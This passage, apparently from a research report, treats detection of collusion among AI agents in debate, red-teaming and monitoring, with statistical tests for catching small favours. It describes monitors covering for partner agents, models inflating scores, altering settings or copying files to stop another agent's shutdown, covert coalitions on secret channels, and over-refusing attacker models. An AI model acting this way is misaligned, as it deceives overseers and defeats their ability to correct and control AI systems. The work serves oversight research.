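For red-team training, the overseer can plant a weakness in the defender, for example by training it to obey any instruction that mentions an overdue invoice. The overseer then confirms that several unrelated attackers find the weakness within their usual number of attempts. The miss rate is the share of runs in which the attacker under test never exploits the weakness. As in debate, the overseer checks whether the miss rate differs between a partner and a stranger, and between a defender close to the pass mark and one far from it.

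Attackers can perform poorly for reasons unrelated to their partner. Liu and colleagues, who used one model for both roles, found that some of their Llama attackers refused to write attacks. They attribute this to Llama's known tendency to refuse too many requests, which sometimes persisted in the attacker role. Another Llama version, trained with the same random seed for its prompts, never refused at the same point in training, and the Qwen attackers refused less than 0.11% of the time. An overseer who looked only at success rates might have concluded that the Llama attacker was holding back to help its defender.

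Skill also changes during training, which shifts the honest baseline. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red's success rate fell whenever a defender learned to block its latest trick. An honest attacker may well do worse against its regular defender than against a newcomer, because the regular defender has had more practice against it.

The training schedule in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) would make this easier to handle. The attacker and defender take turns training, each for a set number of steps while the other stays fixed. During the attacker's turn, the overseer could bring in a new attacker to face the same version of the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* also rewards the defender for helping with harmless requests, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything. Overseers should measure how often the defender refuses harmless requests, since a defender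 that refuses too much makes every attacker seem to be going easy on it.

Using several defenders provides a comparison group. In one demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders. If an attacker in such a set-up missed a planted weakness in just one defender, it would be worth examining that defender more closely. Training with many defenders also made the attacks more varied, so an attacker that has faced only one defender may miss a weakness because its attacks are too similar.

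To test a monitor, the overseer adds violations to the logs of an agent's work, such as a command that sends a password file to an outside server. The monitor reviews logs from its partner and from a stranger, and each log includes the number of flags the agent has left before it loses access. The two agents need to have done similar work, because a violation is harder to spot in a long session than in a short one. A monitor that is a copy of the agent can cover for it without any signal. Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models to do this in *Model Organisms of Collusion* (2026), but even their untrained models approved 71–79% of the sabotaged items because the sabotage was hard to recognise.

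### Models that make the same mistakes

Without planted cases, the overseer has to rely on mistakes the agents make on their own. Correlated error then becomes a problem, and it gets worse the more similar the two models' errors are.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure called error consistency. Let *c*ₒ be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let *c*ₑ be the share expected if their errors were unrelated:

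*k* = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

If two models are each right 90% of the time, they will match on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually match on 91%, *k* is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to each answer.

Nine models then judged the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own. After controlling for the models' actual accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67% of the time. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model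 51%.

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random picks would have matched 33% of the time. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two models. Kim and colleagues, like Goel and colleagues, found that more accurate models had more similar errors.

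Work from 2026 finds the same problem in newer models. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. To test whether the models erred together because some questions were hard for all of them, Kohli grouped the questions by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups.

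*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. They were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

Copies of one model are likely to be even more alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from a single model, 0.52 between models of one family and 0.47 across families. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its monitor would also misjudge 10% of those tasks. The share of tasks that both get wrong is 0.1² + *ρ* × 0.1 × 0.9, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The monitor then misses 71% of the agent's mistakes if it is a copy, 57% if it comes from the same family and 52% if it comes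 from another. Even with no collusion, the copy's miss rate is 19 percentage points higher than that of a monitor from another family. These correlations come from answering test questions, so the figures for real monitoring could be quite different.

Planted errors avoid most of this difficulty. The overseer plants the same error in the partner's work and the stranger's, and the same monitor checks both, so the monitor's blind spots should affect both miss rates equally.

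When the overseer has to compare two different monitors, it should choose ones whose errors overlap little, and it should measure that overlap because brand names are a poor guide. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model's errors resembled those of a large Qwen model more than the errors of two Qwen models of different sizes resembled each other. Adding an auditor helped most, by 10.0 percentage points, in the set-up whose errors overlapped least with those of the judge it replaced, compared with 3.0 points in the set-up with the most overlap. There were only six set-ups, so this is suggestive at best.

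A very different model may also be weaker. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of just 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the smaller models scored only 66% on the main test, compared with 89% for the leading models. A weaker model used as the stranger would miss many errors through lack of ability, which could hide a partner's favouritism.

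### Leniency toward familiar work

A judge can spot an error and still rate the work too highly. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how far judges favour models from their own family. The study had each of four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge every pair of families on 194 prompts in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

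Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's bias towards its own model family by comparing its support for that family's answers with the support other judges gave them. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a bias of 7.6 points in both cases. Across all four families, the bias ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would confuse bias with answer quality. That comparison gave a gap of 16.0 points for Qwen and almost none for Yi, but Qwen's answers were the best in the group and Yi's were the worst, so even an unbiased Qwen judge would have appeared to favour Qwen.

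A collusion test needs the same correction. Debater A may miss more of debater B's errors than of an unfamiliar debater's because B writes better arguments. Comparing A with other debaters who face B removes that effect, which is another reason to have every debater face every opponent.

Familiarity probably accounts for much of this bias. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's text as in other text. When Awuni and colleagues allowed for predictability, the estimated bias fell by 61%. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the leniency, but it suggests that overseers could try, as a check, having an unrelated model paraphrase both opponents' arguments before the debater sees them.

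Earlier research seems to have overstated how much judges prefer their own answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model often can't judge well on questions it got wrong, so it may pick its own wrong answer more or less by chance. They had each judge compare its own wrong answer with a better one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's equally wrong answer. They count as self-preference only how much more the judge favors its own wrong answer than the other model's.

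With this comparison, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. On one set of open-ended tasks, a small Llama model gave 39.1% of its support to its own inferior answers, but this was only 6.8 points more than it gave to the other model's inferior answers. Some bias remained, especially in one Gemma model, where the excess was 22.9 points. Likewise, in a debate, the stranger's errors need to be as hard to find as the partner's.

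A model can be much more lenient when it reviews something it has just done. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and computer actions. The same action was shown either earlier in the conversation as the model's own or in a new conversation as something a user had supplied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it appeared as their own.

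In another test, Khullar and colleagues had models rate whether their own code was correct. They scored the ratings by AUROC, here the chance that a model rates a random correct piece of code above a random faulty one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it did so in the same reply that contained the code. In an extreme case, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

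The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. Telling a model that it had written something made little difference. This is a problem for an overseer who gives a debater the same text twice and changes only the supposed author's name, because the debater may ignore the name. The overseer should also run a version in which the partner writes its own argument before the error is planted. Khullar and colleagues think this bias probably has different causes from deliberate collusion, but either one would make a monitor less likely to report an unsafe action.

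### Models that protect other models

Some experiments come closer to a deliberate favour. In 2026, Potter and colleagues reported that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI agent, more often if the two have worked well together. *Peer Preservation in LLMs: A Replication and Deep Dive* describes these experiments and repeats some of them. In one, a model scores 20 answers from another agent, which the company will retire if its score falls below a pass mark. The answers are bad enough that the agent would fail if scored honestly. The model also reads a summary of its past work with the agent, which includes a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

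The replication tested five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and relationship. In most tasks, models again did more to protect agents they had a good history with. Besides inflating scores, they sometimes changed a setting to prevent the shutdown or copied the agent's files to another server. The size of the effect is less certain, because some results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, although those for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10.

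This looks much like the case of the sumo wrestler who needs an eighth win, because there is a pass mark and a rival with a reason to help. The replication also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and four models protected the human about as much. That result points more to a general reluctance to cause harm, or to harm someone who has been helpful, than to loyalty among AIs.

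Kindness was an unlikely explanation in sumo, because a wrestler gives up a lot by losing on purpose. It is much more plausible for a model, which gives up nothing obvious by inflating a score. If the model inflates scores for everyone who faces shutdown, the effect cancels out in the partner-specific excess, since the stranger benefits too. If it spares only those with a good record, the effect does not cancel out, so the overseer would still need to check whether the favour is returned. A one-sided favour still makes the score useless, whether or not it counts as collusion.

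Several details of the replication matter for anyone who designs a similar test:

- The smallest Qwen model looked up its history with the other agent only about 46% of the time, until a one-sentence reminder raised this to 99%. A model that doesn't know who its partner is can't favour it.
- More reasoning led to more protection in Gemini 3 Flash but less in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so the amount of reasoning should stay the same across conditions.
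- In one small model, the total rate of protective behaviour barely changed between stages of training, but copying files became rarer and behaving differently when unmonitored became more common. A test for one kind of favour could therefore show an improvement that isn't real.
- Some Claude models openly refused to carry out the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An overseer can see a refusal, unlike an inflated score.

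Reading a model's reasoning could help explain a suspicious result. In 99% of the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that contained protective misconduct, the model acknowledged that its actions conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification.

### Where the sumo analogy fails

A wrestler who throws a bout can expect to meet the same opponent again, and both will remember what happened. An AI agent may exist for a single debate and retain nothing afterwards. Payback between agents therefore needs some other link between one contest and the next:

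- **Persistent memory.** An agent that keeps notes can record who spared it. The overseer can read the notes or delete them.
- **Training updates.** If mutual leniency earns both agents more reward, training can strengthen it in both, even though neither remembers any particular debate. The favour and its return would then develop gradually over thousands of contests, so the sudden drop at the next meeting that gave the wrestlers away might never appear.
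- **Shared weights.** If the two agents are copies, one may treat a favour to the other as a favour to itself. Neither has to pay anything back.

A lack of returned favours is therefore weak evidence of honesty, especially between copies. Some of the other signs of collusion found in sumo would still be useful. If one copy protected another only when the other was in danger, the results would show more favours for that partner than for others, even if the partner never returned them.

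Training can strengthen leniency only if the scoring rules let both sides gain from it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It can arise under the joint rewards that Irving and colleagues warned against, or if the judge penalises both debaters for an inconclusive debate. Overseers can look for such rules before they collect any results.

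It can also be unclear which contests involved the same agent. A wrestler keeps his identity for a whole career, but as Idowu and colleagues point out, developers can copy, slightly modify or restart an AI agent at almost no cost. Records under one product name may combine several versions that behave differently, and a new version may seem to have no link to another agent even though it inherited an old partnership with it. Overseers need to record which weights, instructions and memory each agent had in each contest.

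A pattern between two partners can also arise by accident. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes three low-tech strategies that came under suspicion in a contest between programs because they cooperated with some opponents and not others. The opponents they cooperated with used a standard method for recovering from misunderstandings, which happened to trigger exploitable behaviour in the three strategies. The paper concludes that collusion is essentially undetectable when the trigger is something a sensible honest player might do anyway.

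In the same way, a debater might stumble on a phrase that stops its rival from objecting. An overseer could have a stranger use the phrase and see whether the rival stops objecting again. If it does, the overseer would have identified the trigger, but wouldn't know whether the two debaters had developed it as a private channel or one had found a weakness in the other. In either case, the overseer would know that the rival can't be relied on to object, and could retrain or replace it.

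## How many contests a test needs

An honest agent in an even match will win 55 or more of 100 contests by luck nearly one time in five. An overseer therefore needs many contests to catch a small favour, and halving the size of the favour roughly quadruples the number needed. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from standard formulas, not published findings.

### Testing a win rate against 50%

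Suppose honest contests are even, as they should be between two copies of one model that swap sides at random. To test whether an agent's true win rate differs from 50%, the overseer needs about this many contests:

*n* = [(*z*ₐ × 0.5 + *z*ᵦ × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

- *p* is the win rate under the collusion that the overseer wants to detect, so *p* − 0.5 is the excess win rate.
- *z*ₐ sets the false-positive rate. It is 1.960 for a two-sided rate of 5%, which means that an honest agent has a 2.5% chance of a flag for winning too often and a 2.5% chance of a flag for winning too rarely.
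- *z*ᵦ sets the power. It is 0.842 for a power of 80%.
- 0.5 and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) measure how much a single result varies, under honest play and under collusion. They are standard deviations, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0.

For an excess of 25 percentage points, the size that Duggan and Levitt found on the last day of sumo tournaments, *p* is 0.75. The numerator is 0.980 + 0.364 = 1.344. Dividing by 0.25 gives 5.38, and squaring that gives 28.9, which rounds up to 29 contests.

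| Excess win rate | Share of contests rigged | Contests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 50% | 29 |
| 10 points | 20% | 194 |
| 5 points | 10% | 783 |
| 1 point | 2% | about 19,600 |

The middle column follows from the sumo calculation, in which rigging a share *f* of otherwise even contests produces an excess of *f*/2. The test therefore needs about 8/*f*² contests, so a pair that rigs a tenth as often takes about a hundred times as many contests to catch. The number of contests a pair can rig unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number it plays.

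These numbers include only contests in which the overseer knows which side a deal would favour. If two agents take turns losing to each other, each still wins half the time overall, so the overseer has to count wins by whichever agent needed one. Contests where the overseer knows this may be scarce. Hori and Iwamoto had about 3,000 sumo bouts from after the 2011 scandal, but their last-day estimate was only as precise as one from about 43 evenly matched contests. Testing for the 11-point excess they had measured before the scandal takes about 160 such contests.

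The formula assumes that the number of wins follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using this approximation in tests of language models with fewer than a few hundred data points. With 29 contests, for example, an overseer who wants to keep the false-positive rate under 5% can flag only 21 or more wins, or 8 or fewer, because wins come in whole numbers. The exact false-positive rate is then 2.4%, and the power is only 71%. With 30 contests, the overseer can flag 21 or more wins, or 9 or fewer, which gives a false-positive rate of 4.3% and a power of 80%.

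An overseer who already knows the honest win rate needs far fewer contests. Telling a 55% win rate from a known 50% takes about 780 contests. If the overseer has to estimate the honest rate from a comparison group, it takes about 1,565 in each group, or four times as many in total.

A test that assumes the wrong baseline can flag honest agents, and the risk grows with the number of contests. Suppose an honest agent's true win rate is 52%, perhaps because it is slightly better than its rival. A test that assumes 50% would flag it about 20% of the time after 783 contests and almost every time after 19,600. Larger samples therefore need a more exact baseline.

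### Comparing miss rates on planted cases

With planted cases, the overseer compares how often an agent misses errors by its partner and by a stranger. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes in medical research, gives a formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* = [*z*ₐ√(2*m̄*(1 − *m̄*)) + *z*ᵦ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) + *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))]² / (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, *m̄* is their average, and *n* is the number of cases in each group. The overseer needs 435 cases per group, or 870 in all, to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%. The comparison of win rates, which also had a 5-point gap, took 1,565 contests per group. This one needs fewer because rates near zero vary less by chance than rates near 50%.

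Planting the same errors in both opponents' work can reduce the number further. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of pairing for comparing language models, because some questions are hard for every model and taking the difference on each question removes that shared difficulty. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions with pairing and about 1,450 without. About 230 errors, each shown once in the partner's work and once in the stranger's, are enough to distinguish miss rates of 5% and 10% if the agent's misses on the two versions of an error have a correlation of 0.5.

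The partner-specific excess described earlier needs more cases because it combines four miss rates, and the chance variation in all four adds up. If *E* is the excess and the sum runs over the four conditions, the number of cases per condition is about:

*n* = (*z*ₐ + *z*ᵦ)² × Σ *m*(1 − *m*) / *E*²

In the earlier debate example, the miss rates were 30%, 12%, 14% and 10%, and the excess was 14 points. Detecting an excess of that size takes about 211 planted errors per condition, or 844 in all. If the debater missed 15% of its partner's errors at high stakes and 10% in every other condition, the excess would be 5 points, and the test would need about 5,000 planted errors in all.

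### When contests repeat the same questions

All these numbers assume that the contests are independent. An overseer with only 50 debate questions may run each one many times, but results on the same question tend to be similar. If agent A knows more about tax law than agent B, A will win most of the debates on a tax question, and the fiftieth debate on that question will add little to what the first few showed.

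*GYROval* (2026), which tests the cultural values of language models, takes a correction for this from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each question appears in *m* contests, and results on the same question have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of contests grows by a factor called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 50 contests per question and a correlation of 0.05, *D* is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the test for a 5-point excess needs about 2,700 contests instead of 783. In an even match, a correlation of 0.05 means that A's honest win rate typically varies by about 11 points from one question to another.

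Repeating questions can't make up for having too few of them, because the results from each question are worth at most 1/*ρ* independent contests, or 20 here, however many times the overseer runs it. With fewer than 40 questions, no number of debates would be equivalent to 783 independent contests.

Real tests of language models show dependence of this size and larger. Miller recalculated the margin of error for Anthropic models on several standard tests, allowing for related questions. The new margin was 1.88 times the simple calculation's result on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in many languages, and 3.05 times on a reading test with many questions about each passage. Squaring those ratios gives design effects of about 3.5 and 9.3.

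The usual corrections are unreliable when there are few groups of related results. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate may have a rate of 8–12%.

For copies of one model, the overseer can avoid the problem by assigning sides at random before every contest. Even if the side arguing yes wins 90% of debates on some question, each copy has a 50% chance of getting that side, so the results of honest debates remain as independent as coin flips. Random assignment doesn't solve the problem for two different models, because one may be better at a question whichever side it argues.

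### Testing many pairs

An overseer with 20 agents has 190 pairs to check. At a false-positive rate of 5% per pair, 20 honest agents would produce 9 or 10 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 190 tests. Each pair then has a false-positive rate of 0.026%, and the chance of any false alarm stays below 5%. The stricter threshold raises *z*ₐ from 1.96 to 3.65, so a test for a 5-point excess needs about 2,000 contests per pair, or about 380,000 altogether.

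*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two corrections less strict than Bonferroni's. Holm's method also limits the chance of any false alarm, but it relaxes the threshold slightly after each pair it flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs. It ranks the pairs by strength of evidence, and the tenth-strongest has to pass a threshold ten times as lenient as Bonferroni's. A test at that threshold needs about 1,480 contests per pair. The library corrects for every comparison, including those an analyst might prefer not to report.

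Testing fewer pairs often reduces the number of contests needed. If the overseer picks in advance ten pairs of agents that have something to gain from helping each other, each pair needs about 1,330 contests, or 13,300 in all. This is another advantage of starting from incentives, as economists did when they studied sumo and chess.

Colluding groups can also have more than two members, and twenty agents can form 1,048,555 different groups of two or more. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* finds that no known test is best for every group size and signal strength. The overseer can act on the strongest evidence against any one group or average the evidence over all of them, and which works better depends on who is colluding. Correcting for a million tests raises the number of contests per test only to about 4,000 for a 5-point excess. Collecting contests that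 would reveal each group's collusion is harder.

### When few pairs collude

Even with a large sample, honest pairs can still outnumber colluding ones among those flagged, as in the coin-flip example. Suppose an overseer tests 1,000 pairs with 783 contests each, and 1% of the pairs collude with an excess of 5 points. The test flags 8 of the 10 colluding pairs and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. If only 0.1% collude, the test has an 80% chance of flagging the one colluding pair and still flags about 50 honest ones.

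| | 1% of pairs collude | 0.1% of pairs collude |
|---|---|---|
| Colluding pairs among 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Expected true alarms | 8 | 0.8 |
| Expected false alarms | 49.5 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged pair is colluding | 14% | 1.6% |
| False-positive rate at which half of alarms are true | 0.81% | 0.08% |
| Contests per pair at that rate | about 1,220 | about 1,760 |

A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by the ratio of the test's power to its false-positive rate, which here is 0.80/0.05, or 16. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which examines tools for predicting violent crime, calculates that at a base rate of 1% this ratio must be at least 99 for a flag to be right half the time. At 0.1%, it must be at least 999. The last row of the table is somewhat encouraging, because making collusion ten times rarer increases the number of contests needed by less than half.

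Detectors that judge a single session can't become more accurate by waiting for more contests, and published tests tend to overstate how accurate they would be in use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or abnormal agents in the records of their actions. Attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples, far more than an operator would normally expect. One detector tested in the paper had an AUROC of 0.879, but it would still have raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. If they had hijacked 0.1%, the same error rates would have produced about 250 false alerts for every true one.

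Even a better detector gives mostly false alerts when misbehaviour is rare enough. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor built on a language model that caught 95.4% of misbehaving agents and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. In its test set, 8.1% of cases involved misbehaviour, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. If only 1% of cases had involved misbehaviour, about 15% of its alerts would have been correct.

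A second test on new contests helps more than a closer look at the old ones. In the example with 1,000 pairs, 10 of them guilty, the first test flags about 58. Retesting each of those on another 783 contests would leave about 6 guilty pairs and 2 or 3 innocent ones flagged. The retest adds only about 6% to the total number of contests, although it lowers the overall power from 80% to 64%. But a second test removes only false alarms due to luck. An honest pair that failed because its baseline was wrong will probably fail again, as basketball favourites kept failing Wolfers's test season after season.

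### Stopping early with Wald's test

Overseers usually see results as they come in. If they apply an ordinary test repeatedly and stop as soon as a pair looks guilty, the false-positive rate rises. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise it to about 19%, and an overseer who never stops checking will eventually flag every honest pair. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known psychology study on the benefits of "power posing", in which researchers tested people in small batches and checked the effect after each one. The lead author later disavowed the conclusion, partly because of this repeated checking.

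Abraham Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) describes a way to check the evidence after every observation. The overseer keeps an evidence ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under collusion divided by their probability under honest play. Suppose the win rate is 55% under collusion and 50% under honest play. The ratio starts at 1. Each win multiplies it by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and each loss by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. After 60 wins and 40 losses, it is about 4.5.

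The overseer stops when the ratio crosses an upper or a lower limit. For a false-positive rate *α* and a chance *β* of missing collusion, Wald's approximate limits are (1 − *β*)/*α* and *β*/(1 − *α*). With *α* at 5% and *β* at 20%, the overseer flags the pair at 16 and clears it at 0.21. These limits don't strictly guarantee the error rates, because the ratio usually jumps a little past a limit (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024, *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*). Limits of 1/*α* and *β*, here 20 and 0.2, do guarantee them.

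On average, Wald's approximate version takes about 380 contests if the pair colludes and 270 if it is honest. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs 617. That is fewer than 783 because both tests here are one-sided and check only for too many wins by the side that needs them. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) prove in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that when the two error rates are equal, the average reduction in contests is between 36% and 75%. Their formulas for unequal rates give reductions of 38% and 57% in this example, close to the figures above. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates at least as low can need fewer contests on average.

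### Watching for as long as necessary

Wald's test ends with a verdict, but an overseer may not want to clear a pair permanently. A newer approach uses e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence that average at most 1 under honest play. The evidence ratio is one example. The next honest contest is equally likely to multiply it by 1.1 or 0.9, so on average it stays the same.

Ramdas and colleagues explain e-values through betting. A gambler might start with $1 and, before each contest, bet a tenth of their money at even odds that the suspected agent will win. Each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and each loss multiplies it by 0.9, so the amount in dollars equals the evidence ratio. If the contests are honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler is unlikely ever to get rich.

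Ville's inequality puts a limit on that chance:

P(the ratio ever reaches 1/*α*) ≤ *α*

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most 50%. The chance of ever multiplying it by 20 is at most 5%. An overseer can therefore check the ratio after every contest, flag the pair if it reaches 20, and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% however long the checking lasts.

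If the agent's true win rate is 55%, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about 0.0050, per contest. It has to reach ln 20, which is about 3.0, so detection takes roughly 600 contests on average. About half of colluding pairs would reach the limit within 460 contests, but one in ten would take more than 1,200. For a two-sided test, the gambler can put half the money on each agent, which raises the average to about 740 contests.

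This test is hardly faster than the fixed-size test with 617 contests, and it is slower than Wald's. But it will eventually catch a pair that keeps colluding at this rate, whereas the other two tests miss one in five such pairs. An overseer who commits to a maximum number of contests can use a limit below 20, as *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows, but loses the guarantee by continuing past that maximum.

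The gambler also has to guess the size of the excess. If the true win rate is 52.5%, the gains and losses from betting a tenth of the money each time almost exactly cancel, and the ratio may never reach 20 even though the pair is colluding. The gambler can solve this by dividing the money equally among ten bets, each suited to a different possible size. If one of those sizes is right, its bet has to grow by a factor of at most 200 instead of 20. For a 5-point excess, this raises the average to no more than about 1,070 contests.

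Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) apply this approach to repeated games in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*. For every player and every available action, their test bets that the player would have earned more by always choosing that action. If one of the bets keeps winning, the players are not at a Nash equilibrium. As in the regret audits for pricing software, the overseer must know what each player would have earned from actions it didn't take. In the paper's simulated football game on a small grid, detection time grew with the inverse square of the deviation, as it does for fixed-size tests.

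Checking many pairs requires a higher limit. For 190 pairs, the overseer can divide the 5% false-alarm allowance equally among them and wait for a ratio of 190/0.05, or 3,800. Reaching that ratio takes about 1,650 contests on average for a 5-point excess. Gauthier and colleagues also adapt the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-values. With equal weights on all the tests, their version never raises its first alarm later than the equal-division rule.

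Some tests of collusion produce a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme under honest play, rather than simple wins and losses. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* describes how to convert a p-value into an e-value. One conversion is 0.5/√*p*, which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5. If two separate batches of contests each gave a p-value of 0.01, the overseer could multiply the e-values to get 25, enough for a flag at the 5% level.

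An overseer can even use earlier results to choose the next question. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the auditor looks for weaknesses and follows up on any it finds. But every bet must be fair given all the results so far. If one agent is better at tax law and the overseer keeps choosing tax questions, the gambler will get rich without any collusion.

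## Experiments with language-model agents

Win rates and miss rates take hundreds or thousands of contests to reveal a small favour, because each result carries little information. Several research groups have looked for evidence that reveals more per contest in the agents' choices, their reactions to particular messages, and the numbers their models compute internally. In most of these experiments, the researchers told certain agents to collude, so they could check how often a detector was right.

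### Choices that favour a coalition

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion by its effect on shared work. In one simulation, six agents divide up the tasks of a software project. The agents differ in skills and available hours, so some divisions of the work earn the team more than others, and the researchers can calculate the best one. The agents discuss the work, then each claims tasks. Two of the six can also talk on a secret channel.

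The researchers use regret, the measure of missed gains that also served to audit pricing software. Let *r*ᵢ be the reward credited to agent *i*, *x*ᵢ its choice, and *x*₋ᵢ everyone else's choices. The agent's regret is then:

*δ*ᵢ = max over *x*′ of *r*ᵢ(*x*′, *x*₋ᵢ) − *r*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ)

The coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair with the secret channel. If each member of the pair could have earned 1 more point and each of the other four could have earned 3 more, the advantage is 2 points.

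High regret was the warning sign of collusion in pricing, but in a team the sign is low regret for the suspected pair, because colluders take the best jobs and the other agents end up with higher regret.

The team's total result can hide collusion. In a simulated hospital, the researchers told some coalitions to raise their own reward while keeping the overall result steady. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of medical supplies gained an advantage over the other agents, while the hospital as a whole did about as well as under honest play. Coalitions made up only of department schedulers often failed, since they controlled much less.

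In the software project, Nakamura and colleagues also gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude. An AI judge rated how collusive the messages looked, and the researchers compared its ratings with the coalition advantage. The six models fell into three groups:

- **Collusion in words and choices.** With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, both measures rose.
- **Collusion on paper.** Two Kimi K2 models planned to collude but mostly made choices that didn't help them. In one log, an agent proposed to claim a task publicly so that a colleague would move to another.
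- **Collusion in choices only.** With Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, the judge noticed little, but the coalition advantage rose. For GPT-4.1 mini, it was 18.5% above the baseline.

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether the Kimi agents failed only because others had already taken the good tasks. Letting the colluders choose first made no significant difference, because they didn't take the better tasks available to them. An overseer who reads only messages would therefore accuse some pairs that did no harm and miss others that gained at their colleagues' expense.

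The third group may have an innocent explanation. Two agents who can exchange extra messages may avoid clashing over the same task, which would lower their regret even if they meant no harm. Giving a different pair an equally large but public channel would help test this. The comparison of models also rests on only ten runs per condition. Every agent in a run used the same model, so the results can't show whether similar agents collude more easily.

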